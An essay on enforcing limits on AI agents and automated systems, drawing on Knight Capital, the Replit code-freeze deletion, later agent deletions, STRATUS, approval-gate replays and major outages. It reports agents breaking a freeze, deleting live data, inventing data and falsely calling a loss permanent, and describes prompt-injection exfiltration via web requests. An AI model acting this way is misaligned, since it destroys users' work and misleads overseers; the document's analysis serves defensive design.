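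Knight already had a limit that could have prevented most of the damage. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account whose total position was limited to $2 million, but no automatic control stopped orders when the position exceeded that limit. Staff had to watch the monitoring tool, which did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the position had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in under a second. Even if the program had taken ten seconds to stop, the position would have been about $25 million. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $1.7 million.

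The limit would have had to count orders Knight had sent but not yet seen completed, because a program can send many orders before the first results return. The SEC noted that Knight's position limits left these out. A simpler check would have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. This check would not have needed a dollar threshold, because the program should never buy more shares than customers asked for.

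The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the whole event. But that check would have protected Knight only against a faulty installation. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a different system used leftover test data to quote prices to the market, and it had responded by fixing only that system. A firm-wide cap on open positions would have limited the loss from either mistake, and from others that nobody had foreseen.

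The SEC already required US brokers to have such a cap. Its market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires controls that block orders once they exceed preset capital limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Guards for payments and messages

Payments and newsletters differ in how long they can be delayed and in how their harm adds up, so a safeguard that suits one may not suit the other.

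| Guard | Payments | Messages | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding period | Suits invoices due in several days, but not trades whose price may change | Suits newsletters, but not login codes or urgent alerts | Mistakes that nobody looks for during the wait |
| Value or rate cap | Suits most payments, because losses add up | Suits bulk mail if the cap counts recipients | Mistakes small enough to stay below the cap |
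| Second approver | Suits large or unusual payments | Suits public announcements and new software packages | Mistakes approved out of habit |
| Allow-list of recipients | Suits regular suppliers | Suits colleagues and existing customers | A wrong amount or wrong content sent to the right recipient |

A holding period works less well for payments than for deletions unless somebody reviews the queue. A mistaken deletion is soon noticed because programs fail without the data, but nothing fails while a mistaken payment is waiting. The supplier who should have received the money may not complain until the invoice is overdue. If staff review pending payments at 16:00 each working day, a payment queued at 17:00 on Friday with a 24-hour hold goes out on Saturday before anyone has seen it. It would be safer to release payments only after the next review.

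Holding a message can do harm when the recipient needs it promptly. For example, delaying a fraud warning by an hour gives the thief another hour to steal. The four-hour hold on rejections in Brown and Patterson's mail system did little harm by comparison, because senders already knew about the problem.

An allow-list for payments should contain bank account numbers, not just suppliers' names. Otherwise, an agent that overwrites a supplier's bank details can redirect every later payment without adding anyone to the list. Changes to the list should need a second approver, and they are rare enough for that person to check each one. Publishing a software package should also need a second approver, since a team may do it just once a week and thousands of other systems may install the package within hours. Nobody could have checked each of Knight's trades, which averaged nearly 1,500 a second.

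### Why none of these guards repairs a disclosure

A company can recover some mistaken payments, and a refund or a correction may satisfy the recipient. It can recover much less after a disclosure. As Waghmare and Sufi note, people who read a public message may still know what it said after someone deletes it, so publishing one belongs in class R4.

If an agent posts an access token, the token's owner can cancel it and issue a new one, which isn't possible with information such as a patient's medical history. Replacing the token protects the system from then on but does not reverse anything a stranger did with the old one, such as copying the customer database.

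Caps also work poorly for disclosures, because the harm does not grow steadily with the number of messages. The first copy of a secret may do nearly all the damage. A limit of 100 emails a day still lets an agent attach the whole customer list to a single email. A daily limit on customer records sent out would be more useful, but it could not protect the first person whose record was sent.

Allow-lists fail if a secret goes to a permitted recipient. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes an agent investigating a system failure. It reads logs that happen to contain an access key, summarises them and prepares a message for the engineers' chat channel. Each step is normal and the channel is an approved destination, but the message may reveal the key to everyone in the channel. A filter that looks for the key's exact text may miss it if the agent has encoded or rephrased it in the summary.

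Their system, Cordon, therefore records which results came from which sources and holds all outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. It can then trace the message back to the logs. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 tasks that each caused a forbidden effect when nothing intervened. Checks based on existing defences stopped 14 of the effects in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers chose the tasks because they were risky, so the result does not show how often ordinary work would cause a leak or how many leaks Cordon would miss in practice.

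The safest course is to keep secrets away from any agent that can send messages. Engineers could remove keys from the logs before the agent reads them. If the agent needs confidential data, it could write its summary to an internal folder, and a person could check the summary before sending it.

### From a ban to a budget

External commitments are the hardest part of the proposed boundary to enforce, because most useful services make them constantly. An online shop, for example, sends web pages, order confirmations, delivery instructions and refunds. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do, counts an effect as irreversible if the agent's own software cannot reverse it alone, which makes every email irreversible. A shop that forbade all such effects could not operate. If it required approval for each one, the person approving thousands of routine messages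 a day would soon stop reading them.

The shop can cap how much an agent refunds before a person has to intervene, instead of banning every refund it cannot undo. The protected variable is then the total amount committed in the last 24 hours. This total approaches its limit gradually, like an aircraft's speed and unlike the state of a database.

Suppose the shop's agents normally refund £1,500 a day, and the busiest day last year came to £2,800. The shop sets a budget of £3,000 for any 24 hours and sends every refund over £100 to a member of staff. Let $S$ be the total that the agents have refunded in the last 24 hours, $P$ the total of refunds they have requested but the bank has not yet confirmed, and $B$ the budget. The gate allows a new refund of $x$ only if

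$$S + P + x \le B.$$

The pending amount $P$ matters for the same reason Knight's outstanding orders did. The gate must also check the total and reserve the money in one step, or two agents could each see the last £50 of the budget and both spend it.

The budget should cover a rolling period. If it reset at midnight, an agent could refund £3,000 at 23:55 and another £3,000 at 00:05. Agents also have to share one budget, because ten agents with separate budgets of £3,000 could refund £30,000 between them.

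The worst case depends heavily on what the gate does when refunds reach the limit. Suppose an agent begins refunding every order at 18:00 on a Friday, and nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. With a rolling budget that refills, the agent could refund £3,000 three times, or £9,000 in total. If the gate instead stops all refunds at the first breach until a person restarts them, the agent could refund at most £3,000. Customers owed a refund would have to wait, but the shop could still pay them on Monday.

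A budget gives much weaker protection against slow mistakes. If an agent made £1,200 of wrong refunds every day, on top of the normal £1,500, it would never reach the limit, and the shop would lose £36,000 in 30 days. If the shop compared refunds with returned goods once a week, it would lose at most £8,400 before the next comparison. A lower limit would also reduce the loss, but a limit of £2,000 would have stopped genuine refunds on the busiest day last year.

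The shop should budget email by the number of recipients, because a limit of 500 emails a day does little if one email can have ten thousand recipients. It could allow unlimited order confirmations as long as each one matches a new order and goes only to the customer who placed it, much as Knight could have compared outgoing trades with incoming orders. Newsletters would have their own budget and be held for an hour before sending. Ordinary web browsing would need no cap, but a page that displays customer records should show each customer only their own.

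## Enforcing the boundary on AI agents

A refund budget or a waiting period limits an AI agent only if the agent cannot bypass it. Written instructions are the easiest limit to set but the weakest, because the agent has to interpret and follow them itself. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a website where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database after its user told it not to change anything.

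### The Replit code freeze

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting software companies, posted about his tests of Replit's agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) recounts those posts. On 12 July he described building a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had happily spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan. After complaining on 18 July that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and reports, he found that it had deleted his database.

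The deletion came during a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to the live system. Fortune reports that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all.

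According to Lemkin, Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so he could only tell the agent to observe one. When he tried again on 20 July, the agent broke the freeze in their first exchange of the day. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a routine test of his code without deleting a database.

Lemkin's posts, Replit's replies and the agent's own messages deserve different degrees of trust.

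| Statement | Who made it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the production database | Lemkin | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| Users can restore a whole project with one click | Masad | Fits Lemkin's report that the rollback worked |
| The agent broke an instruction to wait for approval | Lemkin and the agent | Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts |
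| Rollback was impossible | The agent | False |
| The agent "panicked" when its queries returned nothing | The agent | Only the agent's own text supports it |

A language model can write a plausible explanation for something it did even if it has no record of what caused the action. This agent was wrong about the rollback, so its account of its motives, which Lemkin could not test, is weak evidence.

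Other details are also less certain than most retellings suggest. The Stack, a technology news site, doubts that a quickly built test project should be called "production". Lemkin's remark that he told the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS" comes from a video that also covers a database of 4,000 invented people, so the remark may not refer to the deletion. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry like the one on PocketOS, mentions "permanent data loss", which contradicts Lemkin's report. Fortune writes that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means he started the rollback himself.

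### Why an instruction is not a barrier

Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. Masad also announced improvements to the rollback system, plans for staging environments, and work on a planning-only mode where users can discuss a project with the agent without risking the code.

Unlike a freeze written into a prompt, separate databases keep the agent out of production however it interprets its instructions. A staging-only token, which PocketOS lacked, does the same. Planning mode gives the same protection if Replit removes the agent's tools for making changes, but not if it only tells the agent not to use them. An organisation can enforce a freeze on any system by withdrawing the agent's write access until the freeze ends. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reached a similar conclusion about PocketOS, where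 safety rules in prompts and configuration files did not work as enforceable controls.

An agent can also be wrong about what it can undo. Replit's agent described a recoverable loss as permanent. Lemkin might have believed it and rebuilt his database, even though the quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly classes a deletion as reversible has less reason to stop. A gate should look up the operation's class and check for a copy itself, without relying on the agent's assessment of either.

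The Replit case also shows a gap in the proposed boundary. Lemkin restored the database himself with a function he already had, so the deletion was reversible for him. A gate that stopped only irreversible operations, and took the saved checkpoint into account, would have allowed the deletion. It would have limited Lemkin's loss to changes made since the checkpoint, but it would not have enforced his freeze. Waghmare and Sufi accordingly treat reversibility and authorisation as separate questions, and an agent needs limits based on both.

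### Deletions since then

News reports of similar losses continued until at least November 2026.

- In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wiped the database of a personal website hosted by Supabase. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian article based on the developer's Reddit post, reports that the agent reset all 22 tables. The developer could restore much of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.
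- In September, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted a developer's files, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause. A junction is a folder that really points to another place on the disk, so a program that empties it can delete files stored elsewhere.
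- In October, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The raw footage survived. Whether an AI agent was responsible is in dispute.
- In November, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor in Chicago. He had asked it to update some page numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered everything from the version history in Dropbox, a file-storage service, as NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports.

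Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent erased the edited television season. TV4's programme director denied that an AI agent had acted independently and said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. After an investigation, TV4 blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff and not AI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders cannot check either version. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that hundreds of people will have to recut the season.

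How much each owner recovered depended mainly on whether the deletion had reached every copy. Baude lost nothing because Dropbox kept earlier versions of his files. Mastiff's edit would have been just as hard to replace if a tired editor had erased it, so the case supports requiring tested backups regardless of who was to blame. News reports can't show how often agents delete things by mistake, because they don't cover the days when nothing goes wrong.

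The Supabase deletion is the most useful of these cases for anyone designing a gate, because the command looked harmless. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, which manages a database's structure through migrations, files that record each change in order. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure. To make the comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a scratch database that it empties and rebuilds from the migrations.

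The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding its structure from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables missing from that set, for blog posts and access keys, were lost completely.

A gate that filtered commands by name would probably have let this one through, since a comparison sounds read-only. A rule about the command's arguments could have caught it, but only if someone had foreseen that an agent might name the live database as scratch space. A read-only login to the live database would have stopped the reset even if nobody had foreseen this. Antipov recommends read-only access as the default, along with separate test databases and confirmation before commands that change a database's structure. Confirmation would have been the weakest of the three here, because the developer would have had to notice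 one wrong address in a long command.

### An agent that undoes its failed repairs

An agent that repairs a live system needs more than read-only access. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a system that repairs cloud failures without human help but blocks any action it cannot undo. It has one agent to detect a failure, one to diagnose it, one to repair it and one to undo repairs that go wrong. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A conventional program decides which agent acts next.

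STRATUS judges a repair by how serious the system's problems are before and after it. Its severity measure for a state $s$ is

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability) and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, for example, a system with four alerts, three broken agreements and one unhealthy machine would score $4 + 9 + 2 = 15$.

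The repair agent works in transactions of up to 20 commands. STRATUS records the state $s_{\text{pre}}$ beforehand, runs the commands and measures the state $s_{\text{post}}$ afterwards. Writing $\bot$ for a total outage, the rule is

$$\begin{cases} \text{commit} & \text{if } s_{\text{post}} \ne \bot \text{ and } \mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}}) \\ \text{undo} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

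In one of the paper's examples, a faulty service starts with a severity of 15. The agent shuts down every copy, installs a new version and starts three copies. The new version is also faulty, so severity rises to 24 and then 30. Because severity ended higher than it started, the undo agent restores the old version, and severity returns to 15. In another example, the agent moves work off a failing machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move, then falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change. Because STRATUS compares only the final severity with the starting one, the agent can attempt repairs that briefly make things worse, as most replacements do.

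It follows that severity between transactions never exceeds its level when STRATUS detected the failure. Each transaction either ends at or below the level where it began or returns the system to that point. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. Only one agent changes the system at a time.
2. Undoing a transaction restores the saved state exactly.
3. Every transaction has a maximum length.

STRATUS can enforce the first and third for its own agents with a lock and a counter. The second is much harder to enforce. The system records each change on a stack, along with the state before it, and undoes the latest change first. This suits Kubernetes, a widely used program for running services on many machines. Kubernetes continually adjusts the machines to match a stored description, so restoring the old description is usually enough to undo a change. STRATUS also replaces some destructive commands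 with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

The proof assumes that undo is exact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo "remains a practical challenge" for the internal state of applications and for interactions with the outside world. Weber and colleagues' planner for cloud commands had the same gaps. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules for recognising destructive commands may miss some.

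A destructive command that was not refused or replaced could do permanent damage without triggering an undo, because the severity measure does not count lost data. If the agent deleted a table that no program was reading, no alert would sound, severity would stay the same, and STRATUS would commit the change. The severity rule therefore protects only the health of the service, and preventing permanent loss depends on refusing or replacing destructive commands.

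Undo also made the system much better at repairs. Chen and colleagues tested the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13 repair problems in emulated cloud systems, and then removed parts of it.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |

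Without undo, each new attempt started from whatever state the last failure had left, and repeated attempts solved only one more problem than a single attempt. The best competing agent solved 46.2 percent of the problems. STRATUS took three to four times as long and cost about four times as much, mostly because it retried so often.

STRATUS solved half of a second set of 18 problems, compared with 9.2 percent for that set's own agent. But it solved eight of these problems by restarting failed components, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared on restart. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. The comparison with and without undo is stronger evidence, because on the first set STRATUS corrected the causes or triggers of the failures it solved. This comparison supports the proposal's claim that agents can have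 more freedom within the boundary, since an agent that can reverse its mistakes can try more repairs. However, the test was small and used a model from 2024.

### How often an approval gate would interrupt

Refusing every action that can't be undone would be too strict for an agent that sends emails or issues refunds. An approval gate lets some of these actions through. It is a check outside the agent that holds an operation until a person or a rule allows it. The more often the gate requires a person's approval, the more work it creates.

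Waghmare and Sufi estimated that burden in the replay mentioned earlier, which covered 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents and 12,076 proposed calls. About half came from AgentDojo, a security test in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. The rest came from tau-squared-bench, which tests agents in conversation with users. For each call, the researchers noted whether a given rule would have required approval. They did not rerun the agents, so they counted later calls even where a refusal would have changed what happened next.

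The attackers reached their goal in 47 runs. In 29 of these, the researchers could link the success to a particular action. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Linked attack actions held, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask about every action that writes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
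| Reversibility gate, web reading as a possible leak | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Reversibility gate, web reading as harmless | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The whole improvement from 18 to 29 depends on how the gate classifies web reading. Fetching a web page looks like a read, but an attacker can have the agent put private data in the requested address, which sends the data to whoever runs the site. The gate therefore treated such requests as possible disclosures under the rule against leaks described earlier. This setting held 11 more attack actions and only 13 more requests in harmless runs. It would probably hold many more harmless requests from a research agent that spends all day reading the web.

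Harmless runs averaged about 1.6 approval requests each. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, about 15 percent, would have finished without interrupting anybody. If a company's agents handled 200 such tasks a day, staff would receive about 315 requests. At 30 seconds each, answering them would take over two and a half hours. If one request in 2,000 were a dangerous mistake, staff would receive one about every six days and could easily miss it among the legitimate requests.

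The replay used an empty list of approved destinations and no pre-approved budget for actions with a known remedy. A company that set up both would see fewer requests. In a simulation, saving copies of files before an agent added to them eliminated only one harmless request, because only one harmless run included a suitable file change.

All the recordings also came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A newer agent might fall for fewer attacks or take more steps per task, so the 29 actions and 1,904 requests can't be used to predict what a current agent would do. The replay does not show whether people would have refused the attack actions when asked.

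Rules that ignore whether data is recoverable can produce many more requests. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a written rule called "permanent-deletion" for judging a coding agent's actions. The rule covers any direct removal of files, even if they were backed up earlier or are in folders of downloaded code that a programmer can recreate with one command. It does not cover moving a file to a recoverable trash folder, and overwriting falls under a separate rule.

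The advantage is that an agent cannot get around the rule by claiming that a backup exists, which is a reasonable precaution after the Replit case. The drawback is that the rule also covers generated folders, which programmers clear out many times a day. An operator could keep the strict rule but have a program move deleted files to a trash folder, as STRATUS does, provided the agent cannot empty the trash.

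### Testing how often agents destroy things

Gates would matter less if developers could show that their models' harmful mistakes had become rare enough. Developers report their tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it "significantly less likely" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including causing data loss and making unauthorised transactions.

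OpenAI also built a test in response to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The test measures whether a model exceeds its permissions, as in the Replit case, but a model can also destroy data within its permitted scope. A score of zero also doesn't rule out failures, because a model that overstepped 3 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all of 100 independent trials.

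Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also refused fewer legitimate requests, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more work. However, Anthropic writes that the later Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

An operator can't work out how many deletions to expect from either company's comparison with an earlier model. If an agent made one destructive mistake in 10,000 tasks, an operator running 1,000 tasks a day would have one about every ten days. With a model ten times safer, the operator would still have three or four a year, and a single one could erase its only copy of something.

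Independent tests help by separating an agent's safety from its competence. An agent that cannot find the database will not delete it, so it may look safer than a more capable agent. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) therefore pairs each risky programming task with a harmless one that shows whether the agent can do that kind of work. One of its risk categories covers deleting or overwriting protected data or history. In some tasks the user asks for the forbidden action directly, and in others an attacker hides the instruction in a file or a command's output.

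*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects 150 cases in which coding agents cause harmful side effects. About 51 percent involve deleting, wiping or truncating something, and 34 percent involve changing data in place. A case can fall into both groups. In one case, a script cleared a log file and lost the earlier entries. The benchmark includes only harmful cases, so the percentages indicate which kinds of harm to guard against but don't measure how often agents cause them. They suggest that a gate on deletion alone would miss many harmful changes.

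Some destructive actions are attempts at repair. *InfraBench* (2026) examined logs from 515 trials in which agents worked on servers and databases, and flagged three destructive file operations. In one, an agent deleted the live data of a replica in Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several machines. In another, an agent wiped a machine to force it to rejoin the others after a network fault. Wiping a replica can be a sensible repair if the other copies are intact. It was a sensible repair at GitLab, but an engineer chose the wrong server. A gate would have to check the other copies before allowing the wipe. The logs cover only part of the tests, and the reviewers did not record every action they cleared, so three in 515 is not a reliable failure rate.

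Developers can also monitor agents while they work. OpenAI's monitoring system examines Astra's reasoning and actions for signs such as unrequested destructive changes, and can pause or end the task, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). How much data this saves depends on how fast the damage happens. In the alleged Claude Code deletion, files disappeared at about 466 a second, so a monitor that stopped the agent after ten seconds would have saved over 43,000 files but not the first 4,660 or so. If a single call can delete a database, the monitor can protect it only by checking the call before the database receives it.

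## Lasting harm from operations that can be undone

People who depend on a system can suffer lasting harm while it is down, even if the operator can undo the mistake that caused the outage. The proposal to restrict only irreversible operations overlooks this harm because it assumes that people only lose time when a mistake can be undone. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but some hospitals and airlines were still dealing with the consequences days later.

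### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches business computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, installed on each computer, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends the sensor small files that describe new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows computers that had loaded the file crashed.

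CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the file's format, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never had to read a 21st value. The July file required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A validator had checked the file beforehand, but it was also written for 21 values.

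CrowdStrike trusted the file partly because four earlier releases of the same type had worked. New versions of the sensor go first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The attack descriptions did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data and designed them for delivery at "operational speed".

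Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet loaded it, but did not by itself repair the others. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the repairs at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina that recorded 8,647 crashes. Most of its machines recovered after a reboot, but technicians had to repair 729. They had to start each one in a restricted mode, sometimes after entering a recovery key for the encrypted disk, then delete the file and restart. ECU Health recovered most devices within 24 hours. Worldwide, about 99 percent of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

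*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose internet-facing services were scanned. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were used directly in patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. About 58 percent of hospital services recovered within six hours, while about 8 percent took more than 48. One of the network scans found 128 failures on the day of the outage, up from an average of six a day before it, so the failures are unlikely to be a coincidence.

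The scans showed whether computers responded but did not measure harm to patients. At ECU Health, the patient records system kept running, and staff could use mobile phones to give medication when nearby workstations were down. The financial losses are clearer. Delta Air Lines expected to lose $380 million in revenue, mostly through refunds and compensation (Fortune, 2024). It cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, according to *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (Rogelberg, 2024), and repairing its computers did not restore the trips passengers had missed.

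The release arguably belonged on the list of irreversible operations all along. CrowdStrike could not restore a customer's crashed computer, and a file installed on customers' machines is an external commitment. But applying the rule consistently would have required approval for every new attack description. The approver on 19 July would probably have let the file through, because it had passed validation and resembled four successful ones.

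Releasing the file in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, would have helped more. If the first stage had covered 1 percent of the affected machines and lasted longer than 78 minutes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Limiting how many machines a change can reach before anyone has seen its results is useful whether or not the operator can undo it.

### Losing the tools needed for a repair

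On 4 October 2021, a command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that engineers had meant only to assess the capacity of the network that connects the data centres. The company had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

In principle, the engineers could have reversed the change as soon as they noticed it. However, Facebook runs servers that translate its web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. When these servers could not reach the data centres, they automatically stopped announcing their location to the internet. This broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to repair outages. Staff had to travel to the data centres, get through physical security and work on equipment that was deliberately difficult to modify. According to Data Center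 Dynamics, the outage lasted seven hours.

A check that looked only for an opposite command would have classed Facebook's change as reversible. Under the stricter definition used here, a change is reversible only if the operator can still undo it afterwards. To apply that definition, a gate would have had to predict that a command for measuring capacity would cut off the whole network. Facebook's audit tool was supposed to catch such commands but failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether a better tool would have succeeded because, as Communications of the ACM notes, the exact command and bug are uncertain.

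### Waiting, repetition and inaction

The harm from an outage depends on who is waiting and for how long. Let $v_i$ be the harm that person $i$ suffers per hour while a system is down, and $t_i$ the number of hours that person is affected. The total is

$$H = \sum_i v_i t_i.$$

Restoring the system stops $H$ from growing but does not reduce it. A gate that checks only whether somebody can restore the system does not account for the number of people affected, the duration or the rate of harm. The rate can also change. For someone waiting for an ambulance, the tenth minute may be more harmful than the first.

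Small harms can add up even when no single operation looks serious. Suppose an agent deals with a recurring fault by restarting a company's booking system five times each working day, and each restart takes two minutes. Over 250 working days, the system is down for about 42 hours, and if 200 employees wait each time, they lose more than 8,000 hours of work. STRATUS's severity measure would miss this loss because it compares the system's health only before and after each repair. The company could cap the total downtime an agent may cause in a month, much as the shop capped its refunds.

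Harm can also build up after the original fault is reversed. In October 2025, a defect in software that manages network addresses made DynamoDB, an AWS database service, unreachable (InfoQ, 2025). Vonng's summary of AWS's timeline puts the fault at just under three hours, but problems with starting new servers lasted about another 11 hours. Kanaries, a software vendor, attributes these problems to the expiry of leases, which are temporary claims on physical servers. AWS's software has to keep renewing leases through DynamoDB, so they expired while the database was unreachable. According to the unsigned site Resiliency Architect, the software then queued renewals faster than it could complete them, and those that timed out went back into the queue.

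Those leases ended because the software could not renew them. Nobody gave a command to end them, so a gate that checks commands could not have prevented the loss. A website's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity to browsers, can lapse in the same way. It expires on a fixed date, and if nobody renews it, browsers warn visitors away. An administrator can install a new certificate in minutes but cannot bring back the customers who left. Data is also lost permanently when its retention window closes.

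A gate can also cause such a loss. Suppose an agent notices on Friday evening that the provider will permanently erase a mistakenly deleted database on Sunday. The agent asks to restore the database, but the gate treats restoration as an overwrite and holds the request until somebody can review it on Monday, after the data is gone. An organisation therefore needs alarms for approaching deadlines, and a gate needs a rule for handling requests that nobody answers in time.

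### Irreversible acts that cannot wait

Some irreversible acts are urgent because they stop a greater loss. If an access token leaks, its owner should usually revoke it at once. Revocation is typically permanent, and every program that relied on the token stops working until it gets a new one. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would require an agent to ask first, because it puts all changes to credentials in class R3. While the agent waits for an answer, a thief downloading at 100 megabits per second could copy 45 gigabytes an hour.

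Suppose a share $q$ of proposed revocations are mistakes that an approver would catch, and each would cost $L$ if it went ahead. A real leak costs $h$ per hour, and approval takes $t$ hours. Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if

$$qL > (1-q)\,h\,t.$$

If one revocation in ten is a mistake costing £5,000, and a real leak costs £2,000 an hour, waiting an hour for approval saves an average of £500 but costs an average of £1,800. Waiting is worthwhile only if the approver answers within about 17 minutes, which is unlikely in the middle of the night. The agent should instead be able to revoke a token immediately under narrow conditions, such as when the token has appeared on a public website. The organisation should also cap how many tokens the agent can revoke, since a faulty agent could otherwise lock everyone out. Where the provider lets customers disable and later re-enable a token,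 the agent can stop the thief without revoking the token permanently.

The CrowdStrike repairs also relied on operations that a gate might hold. Technicians deleted a file from a system folder, and at ECU Health they also reimaged about 250 machines, replacing the contents of each disk with a standard copy. A gate that sorted commands by type would have allowed the harmful update and delayed the deletions and overwrites that repaired the damage. A better gate could allow the file deletion because the sensor would download a corrected file, but somebody would have had to add that exception during the emergency.

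Delays can still be worth accepting. Santosh Janardhan, the Facebook vice president who wrote the company's account, thought that stronger everyday security justified a slower recovery from a rare outage. But by the same reasoning, it is better to act quickly when the urgent task is a security measure, such as revoking a stolen token.

### Adding a time limit

The proposal's definition of reversibility already includes a time limit, so an organisation could set a limit for each service and count any longer outage as irreversible. With a one-hour limit, Facebook's seven-hour outage would count as irreversible, as would CrowdStrike's update for most recipients. This answers the objection that the boundary doesn't account for lost time, but it makes the boundary much harder to apply.

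Under a time limit, the same operation can be reversible for one organisation and irreversible for another. Tully and colleagues measured how long record-sharing systems were down at 52 healthcare organisations after the CrowdStrike update. The median was 5.1 hours, and the middle half took between 2.5 and 8.1 hours. The update was therefore irreversible for more than three quarters of these organisations under a two-hour limit, and for about a quarter under an eight-hour limit. To classify the update before releasing it, CrowdStrike would have had to predict how quickly each customer's staff could repair their machines. The time of day also mattered. ECU Health's records system stayed up partly because the update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using its servers.

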